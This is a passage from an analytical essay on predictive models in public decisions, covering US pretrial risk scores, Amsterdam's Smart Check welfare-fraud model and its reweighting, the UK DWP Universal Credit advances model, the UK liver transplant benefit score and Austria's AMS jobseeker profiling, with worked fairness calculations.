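All these calculations assume that courts follow the score automatically. American judges do not, so their own decisions are the more realistic standard of comparison. In a 2018 study of bail in New York City, Kleinberg and another group of co-authors found that a machine-learning model could predict missed court dates better than judges did. According to *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), following the model could also have reduced both the number of people in jail and racial disparities. Even if the best possible system has to trade fairness against utility, it can still improve on current practice in both respects. But the comparison was hard to make because there were no outcomes for jailed defendants, and the gains would occur only if judges followed the model.

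Studies of actual courts have found much smaller effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, partly because judges often override them. They found little evidence on whether the overrides make decisions better or worse.

Virginia gave its judges risk scores for sentencing serious offenders. Stevenson and Doleac found that people with higher scores received longer sentences and people with lower scores received shorter ones, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). But judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and used the scores less over time. The hoped-for gains in public safety did not appear. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending and also a traditional reason for mercy, so a judge who is lenient towards a 19-year-old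 may be disregarding the prediction for a reason that was never part of the model's objective.

Randomised trials give the clearest evidence. Several have tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use. It scores defendants on their age and eight facts about their criminal history, and a local set of rules turns the scores into a recommendation. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges received the PSA in some cases but not others over 30 months from 2017 to 2019. The PSA had little overall effect on their decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. The effect a trial measures may depend on its design. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate how the estimate would have changed if the experimenters had assigned the scores to cases differently.

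In a similar trial in four Utah counties, the PSA had a clearer effect. Judges there made the first bail decision from a paper file, without a hearing. Imai and colleagues report data on 9,855 first arrests. When the PSA system recommended release without cash bail, judges who could not see the recommendation released the defendant on those terms in 20% of cases. Judges who could see it did so in 28% and demanded cash in the other 72%. Across all cases, the share released without cash bail was 18% without the PSA and 24% with it.

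It is not clear whether the judges were wrong to do so. Among defendants for whom the PSA would have recommended release but whose judges did not see the PSA, 14.0% of those given cash bail had a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with 9.8% of those released without it. The judges may have noticed something in the police officer's statement that the PSA did not take into account. Demanding cash may also have made some people more likely to reoffend, and the raw figures cannot separate the two explanations.

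Scores may have more influence when an agency builds them into its procedures than when a judge receives them as advice. In a different Virginia experiment, researchers randomly chose pretrial services agencies to adopt supervision guidelines based on a risk tool. Defendants at those agencies were nearly twice as likely to be released before trial as defendants elsewhere, and those released were on average less risky.

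## Testing welfare-fraud models for bias in Amsterdam and the UK

A public body can test a model for bias before using it on anyone. Rotterdam wrote a program to do this but never ran it. From 2017 to 2021 the city used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its training data and found 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, and how well people spoke Dutch, which is a proxy for ethnicity. To isolate the effect of a trait, the journalists scored everyone in the training data twice, for instance as a man and as a woman. They found that the model gave higher risk scores to women, young people, parents and people who spoke little Dutch. They could not check whether these groups broke the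 rules more often, because the city withheld the results of its investigations, citing privacy. By Rotterdam's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better than picking people at random.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019 and tried to avoid such faults from the start. It also let outside journalists test the model. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of systems in use are still comparatively rare. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, privacy law prevented Amsterdam from handing over applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests on them and sent back the totals.

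Amsterdam's Smart Check model screened new welfare applications. Normally a caseworker reads each application and sends the suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) cites a city official as saying that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The model was meant to replace the caseworker's first review, so that the city would investigate fewer people and a larger share of investigations would find a problem. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought it could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

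The model had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", which calculates a separate contribution for each input and for some pairs of inputs, then adds them up. Staff could therefore see which inputs had raised a score, unlike officials in the childcare benefits case. Smart Check sent applications scoring above 0.56 to the investigators.

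The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using the label "investigation-worthy". The label recorded a judgement about an application rather than a proven error, and the city admitted that staff had applied it subjectively. Over half of the training cases had this label, compared with about 7% of beneficiaries.

A model trained on such a file will overstate everyone's risk unless someone corrects it. If the cases behind each label otherwise resemble ordinary applications, the correction is

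true odds = odds given by the score × (odds of the label among ordinary applications / odds of the label in the training data).

Suppose half of the training cases carried the label but 7% of ordinary applications deserve it. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. Multiplying by 0.07/0.93 to correct for the lower rate gives odds of 0.096, or a probability of about 9%. A threshold that appears to select applications more likely than not to have a problem would then select many with only a 9% chance of one. Raising the threshold would solve this, because the correction doesn't change the ranking of applicants.

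### The first results and the choice of a measure

In its first realistic test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 53.04% | 34.58% | 1.53 |
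| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | 1.70 |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | 1.29 |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | 0.84 |

Lighthouse Reports does not name the dataset behind these figures. The false positive shares fit the 2021–22 applications, where it says the model was 30% more likely to wrongly select non-Dutch applicants, but the other rates fit the training files better. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion of applications that needed no investigation, which is 40% for non-Dutch applicants and 53% for Dutch ones. The base rates, meaning the proportions that did need investigation, are therefore 60% and 47%, far above the 7% of applicants whom caseworkers normally flagged. The table soundly compares the two groups within one dataset, but it poorly indicates how likely an ordinary applicant was to be flagged.

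Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of the measures, but Dutch applicants had a higher false discovery rate, meaning that a flag on one of them was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose false positive share as its measure of bias because needless investigations harm applicants, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it saw as a measure of the model's efficiency that ignored the overall effect on vulnerable people.

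False positive share is also easier to calculate, because the city needs to recheck only the people the model flagged. The false positive rate depends on people the model did not flag as well, and for them the city had only its caseworkers' opinion.

The drawback is that the measure averages the burden over everyone in a group, including people whose applications did need investigating. If the city had cut the non-Dutch share to 13.70%, the burden per head would have been equal. But a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applications were in order, so the mistakes would have fallen on a smaller part of that group. A non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant.

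The 2021–22 test also showed that the model was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as people of Western nationality. The city then measured its caseworkers in the same way and found the opposite bias: they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The model's bias was also larger than the caseworkers', so a model trained on an office's old files evidently does not always reproduce the office's bias.

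### Reweighting the training data

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if the bias remained, so it changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to applicants of Western nationality and less to the others among cases that had deserved investigation. It did the opposite among cases that had not.

In an invented example with 100 past cases from each group, 40 Western and 60 non-Western cases were investigation-worthy. If nationality and the label were unrelated, each group would have 50 investigation-worthy cases. In a common version of the method, the weight is this expected number divided by the actual number.

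| Past cases | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |

After weighting, half of each group's cases carry the label. An input that merely reveals nationality no longer helps predict the label, so training is less likely to produce a model that uses that input as a proxy. Setting the weights requires each past applicant's nationality, but the finished model does not need it.

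This helps if the difference between 40 and 60 is a fault in the records and does harm if the difference is real, as with the equal-recall requirement that Blum and Stangl studied. Amsterdam had no independent check of which was true. Its caseworkers' record of wrongly flagging Dutch nationals gave no particular reason to suspect that they had been stricter with non-Western applicants.

On the old applications, reweighting almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew. The original model was also more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and reweighting widened this difference, which the city had not looked for.

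Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting by nationality might help migrants as a whole but leave migrant women worse off, and that correcting for this might leave out migrant women in certain districts. As groups are divided further, the number of subgroups grows quickly and each contains fewer people, so an auditor soon has too little data to test them.

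### The 2023 pilot

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025. It marks the model as out of use but still lists as advantages more equal treatment on almost every sensitive characteristic and fewer needless investigations.

In the pilot, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, reversing both of the original biases. It also sent more people to investigators than before, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than those of caseworkers.

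The low threshold probably explains the extra investigations, as Lighthouse Reports suggests, but it does not explain the reversal as easily. The reversal may have occurred because the 2023 applicants differed from those in the training files, so the weights that balanced the old cases overcorrected for the new ones.

Chance is another possible explanation. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The women's rate is 22% higher, but the difference is only 18 people, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six even if the model treated the sexes alike. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, the ratio would be the same, but chance would produce a gap at least that large only about one time in thirty. The strength of the evidence depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged as well as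 on the ratio.

The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a different account from Lighthouse Reports. It reports that the final evaluation found better performance than the old method and fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account deserves more weight on performance because it publishes its method and data, though it acknowledges that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. The two accounts differ less on bias than they appear to, since the project's manager said that the city could not definitely say the model was not discriminating.

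In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project for that reason, and the city council later agreed. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had called for an end to the experiment in March 2022, partly because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, if a model caught 60% of fraudulent applications and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, 84% of the applications it flagged would not be fraudulent, although some of those might contain honest mistakes worth correcting.

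Ending the pilot put caseworkers back in charge, and by the city's own analysis they were biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on this human bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that going back to caseworkers was also a decision. He is right that a model should be compared with the existing process, not with perfection. But Smart Check was not clearly better than that process, since it led to more investigations and found little more. If it had halved the number of needless investigations, a 22% gap between women and men would have been easier to defend, because fewer women would have been needlessly investigated.

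### Whether reducing one bias must increase another

Lighthouse Reports overstates the general lesson it draws from the larger gap in false discovery rates. It says that where base rates differ, reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition", and calls this mathematically guaranteed. The proofs that followed the COMPAS dispute show only that a model cannot be equal on all the measures at once, so a model that is unequal on all of them could still become less unequal on several.

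Its own figures contain a counterexample. If the city had randomly cancelled 22.5% of the original model's flags on non-Dutch applicants, the remaining flags would have been right as often as before, so the false discovery rate would not have changed. The other three gaps would have shrunk. The last column of the table shows a model that makes no mistakes.

| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | Original model | After random cancellation | Perfect model |
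|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 18.5 | 6.5 | 12.7 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0 |

The gap in recall would also narrow, from about 15 points to 1.5, but the gap in the false omission rate, which Lighthouse Reports did not consider, would grow from 12 points to 15. A perfect model would leave only the gap in flag rates that comes from the different base rates. Greater accuracy can therefore reduce several kinds of bias together.

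Nobody should adopt random cancellation, because for every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants the city would miss another 80 applications that deserved investigation, and it would be using nationality to decide whom to excuse. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who wrote a report on fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, makes a related objection in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*. Weerts says there are countless ways to make two groups' numbers equal, and many have nothing to do with the reason for wanting equality. The numbers also cannot show whether a difference is justified.

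The results in Amsterdam thus depended on the city's data and how it reweighted them. Another method might have done better or worse. The same is true of the harm to parents, which was not mathematically inevitable and which the city could have found by testing for it.

### The UK's model for Universal Credit advances

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has kept using its fraud model despite measured disparities. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can request a repayable advance to live on until their first payment. In 2024–25 the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. It introduced the model in 2021–22, after auditors reported around 100,000 suspected fraudulent advances in 18 months. The model, trained on past claims and fraud referrals, estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, and an official reviews high-scoring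 requests before payment. Earlier, every claimant had to attend an appointment in person.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of a year's requests, measures the flag rate and precision, the share of flagged requests that officials then refused. The department compared each group with the largest group in the same category and called a ratio "notable" if it fell outside the usual limits of 0.80 and 1.25.

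| Group | Compared with | Flag rate, as a ratio | Precision, as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 or over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
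| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 for the oldest group is less alarming than it looks, because that group made up only 0.1% of the data. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is harder to dismiss. The model flagged them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but its flags were correct only slightly more than half as often for the older group as for the younger one. The department concedes that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" for older claimants and has promised to retrain it.

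It took the results for couples and for people with an illness as signs of a good model, because both ratios were below 1 in each case. But a model can pass that test even if its flags are much less accurate for one group. If the model flagged 100 single claimants and 20 of the flags were right, it would flag 83 claims among the same number of requests from couples, and only four of those flags would be right. Couples would receive 79 mistaken flags, almost as many as the 80 for single claimants, although officials found a fifth as much fraud among them.

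The same calculation for nationality shows that the assessment of bias depends on the measure. If the model flags 100 requests from UK nationals and 20 of those flags are right, it would flag 227 of an equal number of requests from non-UK nationals, with 44 flags right and 183 wrong. Its precision is about the same for both groups, but its false positive share, the measure Amsterdam chose, is 2.3 times as high for non-UK nationals. Amsterdam had regarded a ratio of 1.3 as a worrying sign of bias.

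The department argues that such gaps do not show that one group is more dishonest. Fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so their requests may resemble those of genuine claimants from a particular group. This may well be true, but officials then check those genuine claimants by mistake.

Its stronger arguments concern what happens after the model flags a request. An official always makes the decision and is not told that the model made the referral. Some low-scoring requests go to the same officials as a control group, which makes it harder to assume that every referral is suspect. The median delay for flagged requests that an official approved was one day. A day without money can matter a good deal to someone who has asked for an advance, and the median does not show the longest waits, but such a delay is much milder than an unannounced home visit.

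Human review does less to make the statistics reliable. As in the benefits office example, if officials are quicker to refuse claims from one group, the model will appear more precise for that group. Hiding the model's score from officials does not prevent this, because they still see the claim.

The control group gives the department verdicts on people the model did not flag. With enough of these verdicts, the department could estimate recall and the false positive rate for each demographic group, which Amsterdam's data did not allow. The published assessment reports neither figure. It uses the control group only for an overall comparison, in which flagged requests were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as requests in a random sample.

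### Characteristics that the department did not test

Of the nine characteristics that the Equality Act protects, the department tested only age, which it could calculate from dates of birth. It relies on an optional questionnaire for most of the others. It analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people answer, and too few flagged claimants did. The department has therefore published no figures on whether the model treats people differently by sex or ethnic group.

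The 70% rule has a sensible purpose. Suppose the model flags 1,000 people, and of the 600 who state their sex, half are women. The share of women among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on the 400 who did not answer. No calculation can recover the missing answers, but the department could survey a random sample of flagged and unflagged claimants and make more effort to get replies. It could also publish the range that the existing answers allow.

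The assessment also says that nationality "is not a protected characteristic". Section 9 of the Equality Act defines race to include nationality, so a comparison of UK and non-UK nationals appears to fall within the Act. An earlier analysis, from February 2024, treated age, disability, marital status and nationality as protected and found statistically significant disparities for all of them, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The department released that document to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, but blacked out which age groups and nationalities the model flagged more often, and whether disabled people fared better or worse. The department had not tested for race, sex, sexual orientation or religion, and said it had no immediate concerns about these characteristics because the same safeguards applied to everyone.

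Safeguards probably reduce the harm from a biased model, but they don't show whether the model is biased. The department needs some way to find out, because it has a legal duty to consider equality in its work. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that Amnesty International told MPs the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". That description is too strong for age and nationality, where tests did reveal problems, but fair for race and sex under the present rule.

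Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had already concluded that the department had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning. The department then promised to publish its analysis of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. It published its official transparency record for the tool, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*, in December 2025. It withheld 17 of the record's fields, including those on the training data and how often it uses the model, because it believes the details could help fraudsters. That is a reasonable ground for hiding the exact inputs, but a weaker one for hiding how complete the data are.

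Secrecy also limits what a watchdog can establish in public. In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry into complaints about the model. IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that classified evidence satisfied the authority that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor in the model, and that European citizens with protected rights faced no greater risk of disadvantage. Leaving out nationality does not establish that the risk was equal, because other inputs can stand in for it, as the Dutch childcare example showed. The department's figures show a ratio of 2.27 for non-UK nationals as a whole. European citizens may fare better than other foreigners, but the published figures do not separate them.

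In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims such models had referred for investigation, and what the results were for each protected characteristic. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no figures and said that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That statement is consistent with the advances model, which sends requests to an official for review, but it does not answer the MP's question about unequal treatment.

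### What the model saves, and the next one

The department's case for tolerating the disparities rests partly on the money the model protects, but the sum is small. Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, says in a letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that the model directly saved less than £5.0 million in three years, through about 7,000 requests that officials refused. That is at most about £700 per refusal. The department did not tell Trendall whether the savings exceeded the cost of building and running the model.

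The department also says that the model helped to more than halve fraud on advances. It estimates this fraud at £20 million to £85 million for 2021–22 and £0 to £60 million for 2024–25. These ranges overlap so much that the true fall could have been large or zero, and Schofield acknowledges that the department has no random checks to measure it precisely. Other controls also came in during the same years. A model may deter fraud as well as detect it, but no published figure isolates the deterrent effect.

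The number of honest claimants who were flagged can be roughly estimated. At the top of the department's range, fraud and error took 7.5% of the money paid in advances. If a similar share of requests were fraudulent, and flagged requests were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent, about 22% of flags would be correct. Alongside the 7,000 refusals, about 25,000 requests would then have been wrongly flagged, and more if fraud was rarer. Delaying each of those claimants by a day might be acceptable in return for £5 million, but the total doesn't determine whether non-UK nationals should bear more than twice their share of the burden.

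Trendall reported that details of the retraining would appear in an assessment of the model's effectiveness. The department sent an assessment to the Public Accounts Committee in July 2026, and the committee published it in September as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

The department has moved on to claims already in payment. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that it had piloted models for undeclared partners, self-employment, savings and housing costs. Internal documents obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch show disparities in several pilot tools as well as in the advances model, according to its *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*.

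IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (November 2026) reported a live test of a model that picks Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews. The department says that staff will make every decision, but researchers warn that some claimants may be at a disadvantage. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that these reviews check whether people are receiving the right amount, and can uncover underpayments as well as overpayments and fraud. The choice of label will therefore matter again, because a model trained to find any wrong payment could direct staff to people who are owed money, whereas one trained only on overpayments would tend to miss them.

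## Rationing by predicted outcome: UK livers and Austrian job support

Predictions can also determine who gets help when there is not enough for everyone, as in the American hospital programme. The UK's health service offers livers to the patients it expects to gain the most years of life from a transplant. Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), planned to sort unemployed people by their chances of finding work and to spend the most on those with middling chances. The designers of both schemes wanted to get the most from limited resources, but they measured this differently, and neither scheme worked quite as they described it.

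### How the liver score works

Until 2018, British transplant centres shared out livers regionally according to how ill patients were, using a simple formula based on a few blood tests. Since then, livers from donors who died after brain death have gone to a national list. When one becomes available, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) for every patient on the list, and the highest scorer receives the first offer. The score uses 21 facts about the patient, including age, and seven about the donor, according to agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times*.

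The computer makes two predictions for each patient and subtracts one from the other:

TBS = expected years alive with this liver − expected years alive without a transplant.

Both predictions stop after five years. If S₁(t) is the probability that the patient is still alive t years from now with the liver, and S₀(t) the probability without it, then

TBS = ∫₀⁵ S₁(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S₀(t) dt.

A patient who would live another fifty years with a new liver is therefore credited with five at most. The designers chose this limit because they had good data for five years but not for longer, as Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

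Three invented patients show what the limit does.

| Patient's age | Years left without a transplant | Years left with one | Lifetime gain | Without, in the next five years | With, in the next five years | TBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 6 | 36 | 30 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 48 | 2 | 20 | 18 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 66 | 0.5 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 3.7 |

The 28-year-old gains the most over a lifetime, but the five-year score ranks her last. Most of her extra years come after the five-year limit, and she would probably survive much of the first five years without a transplant.

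The limit also means that the score ranks people mainly by how soon they would die without a transplant. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so the first term of the formula is close to 4.5 years for most groups of patients. The score is then roughly 4.5 minus the years a patient would live without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues note the irony that officials had justified replacing the old formula on the grounds that the new score could predict survival after a transplant.

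In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned about the effect on young adults. It pointed out that people who die younger lose more years of life, and that long waits disrupt careers and plans for a family, but the designers kept the limit.

A longer horizon would help younger patients, but it might not put the youngest first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares people who had a transplant with those who did not, over a period long enough for some groups to average more than twelve years of survival. The average gain was 4.9 years for people aged 18 to 29, 6.4 years for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 for those over 70. The youngest gained less than the middle-aged because they lived longer without a transplant, an average of 7.6 years. These averages count survival only up to a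 fixed horizon, so they leave out some of the later decades that a young person might gain. The people who received transplants may also have differed in other ways from those who did not.

### The cancer anomaly

The first version of the score wrongly predicted that, of two patients alike except that one had liver cancer, the one with cancer would live longer without a transplant. This lowered the estimated benefit of giving that patient a liver. For example, if the model predicted that without a transplant the patient without cancer would live for 1.5 of the next five years and the patient with cancer for 2.5, their scores would be 3.0 and 2.0. For most of the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score.

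*Survival benefit of liver transplantation for patients with/without HCC* (hepatocellular carcinoma, a liver cancer) found that patients with the cancer die sooner on the waiting list than similar patients without it. It also found that cancer patients tend to have better liver function, and that most patients without cancer gain more from a transplant. A correct score would therefore still have ranked many cancer patients below others, but because of their better liver function rather than their cancer.

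The fault probably arose because the designers built separate models for patients with and without cancer, using two data sources. If the cancer patients in the records were younger or healthier in other ways, each model could fit its own group fairly well but still give nonsensical results when the computer ranked both groups on one list. Nobody could see the fault in either set of coefficients, and it appeared only when researchers compared the same simulated patients with and without cancer. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* recommends a single model for everyone, which would make this kind of fault easier to spot.

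The health service revised the score in 2022 to correct the bias against cancer patients, but left the five-year limit in place. That appears to be the latest change.

### Who waits and who dies

The best evidence for the scheme is its effect on deaths. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes an earlier simulation that compared allocation by need, by results after surgery and by benefit with the regional system then in use. Allocation by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the population the most years of life. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that deaths on the waiting list also fell in the real scheme's first two years, and that survival after transplants did not worsen.

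It is harder to say how much of this improvement was due to the score. The UK moved from regional lists to a national one at the same time, which would have helped very sick patients in regions that had been short of livers. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the improvement came from this change or from a better measure of need.

Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, used the records of patients assessed in Edinburgh since 2002 to model how the score affects patients of different ages. They report that the scheme moved livers from younger to older patients, reduced short-term deaths on the waiting list and equalised death rates across the age range. The last result suggests that older patients had previously died at higher rates and that the scheme removed this inequality.

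The 2018 liver allocation scheme increased the inequality in waiting times between age groups. Younger patients already waited longer before the scheme, and agediscrimination.info reports that the gap has since widened. Equal death rates on the waiting list also provide only limited equality between ages, because someone who dies at 28 loses far more years of life than someone who dies at 66.

The liver specialist Palak Trivedi told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The newspaper also reported that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, learned by accident that the score existed, then found that her doctors could not override it and she could not appeal. Clinicians allocate some other livers without using the score, so a patient with a low score may still get a transplant, but not through the main route.

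The scheme's evaluators say that they monitor it and investigate signs that it may disadvantage some patients. In a 2024 paper, its developers listed the five-year limit among its weaknesses but did not mention that the limit lowers younger patients' priority. Transplant doctors in Leeds and London had answered criticism of the score in a letter to *The Lancet*, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023). According to a reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay, the doctors wrote that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list, and that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. The second point supports ranking some cancer patients low, but it does not explain why having cancer should raise anyone's predicted survival without treatment.

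To reduce the age bias, Narayanan and colleagues propose that the health service collect better long-term data, require the ages of recipients to match an agreed distribution, or stop using age as an input. They like the last option least, and evidence from *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* supports them. Among the most severely ill patients in that paper, 87.5% of those aged 18 to 35 could expect to survive 180 days on the waiting list, compared with 65% of those aged 65 and over. A score that ignored age would treat the two groups as equally urgent. Longer-term data would address the fault in the current score, which uses age to predict who will die soon but not who has the most life ahead.

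### How AMS predicted a person's chances

The Austrian scheme originated in about 2015, when unemployment was rising faster than the budget for helping people back to work (Bachberger-Strolz, *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz*). AMS commissioned a research company to build a model, later known as AMAS. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) published the model's method and one full set of coefficients. Few of the public bodies in other cases have revealed as much.

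The model made two predictions, based on what had happened to earlier jobseekers. The short-term label was true if a person had at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months. The long-term label required at least 180 days within two years. AMS then sorted people into three groups:

- High: a chance above 66% of meeting the short-term target.
- Low: a chance below 25% of meeting the long-term target.
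- Middle: everyone else.

Each characteristic adds to or subtracts from a total, z, which the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns into a probability. The starting point is an Austrian man under 30 with no more than compulsory schooling, a service job, a good work record, no recent unemployment and no health problem, who lives in a district with a strong labour market. His total is 0.10, which gives a probability of 52%. The model subtracts 0.14 for being a woman, 0.13 for being aged 30 to 49, 0.70 for being 50 or over, 0.67 for a health impairment and 0.15 for care duties, which it counts only for women.

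| Person, otherwise the same as the starting point | Total (z) | Short-term chance of work |
|---|---|---|
| Man, with or without care duties | 0.10 | 52% |
| Woman | −0.04 | 49% |
| Woman with care duties | −0.19 | 45% |
| Man with a health impairment | −0.57 | 36% |
| Man aged 50 or over | −0.60 | 35% |
| Woman aged 50 or over with a health impairment and care duties | −1.56 | 17% |

The last woman's 17% chance would not by itself put her in the low group, because that depends on the long-term target and the published equation covers only the short-term one. The equation does show how sex alone could move someone between the high and middle groups. One earlier short spell of unemployment adds 0.65, perhaps because many seasonal workers return to their old jobs. With such a spell, a man otherwise like the one at the starting point has a 68% chance and belongs to the high group, while a woman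 with the same record has a 65% chance and belongs to the middle group.

The lower score would have helped her, because the middle group was to receive the most support. For a woman near the lower boundary, the same kind of deduction could have meant losing access to an expensive course. An auditor who only counted how often the model lowered women's scores would therefore not have known whether it helped or harmed them.

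### How past discrimination enters the score

The published coefficient for women describes what happened to them in the past, whatever the reason. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women with identical qualifications look for work, and 525 of the men find it in time. Employers would have hired 525 of the women too, but turn away one in fifteen of these because they are women. Only 490 women find work. The model learns the difference between the groups in log odds:

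ln(490 / 510) − ln(525 / 475) = −0.04 − 0.10 = −0.14.

This exactly matches the deduction AMS published. The calculation does not prove that Austrian employers discriminated to this extent, because other differences between men's and women's working lives could produce the same number. But the model would subtract 0.14 whatever the cause.

Discrimination also lowers the score through the woman's work record. Someone who worked less than three-quarters of the previous four years loses another 0.74. If employers' refusals to hire her pushed her below that threshold, her total would fall from −0.04 to −0.78 and her chance from 49% to 31%. Deleting sex from the model would remove the deduction for sex but not the one for work record, which is five times as large.

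The prediction could still be accurate. If employers continue to turn women away, women will find work less often, and an employment service may need to know this to help them. Unlike the American hospital score, which equated low spending with good health, the AMS score could predict a person's prospects correctly and still lead to the wrong decision about support, depending on how the service uses it.

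### Why the middle group was to receive most support

AMS expected people in the high group to find work quickly without much help. It thought expensive programmes did too little for people in the low group, so it planned to offer them cheaper advice and support from outside organisations. AMS therefore thought money would make the most difference for the middle group.

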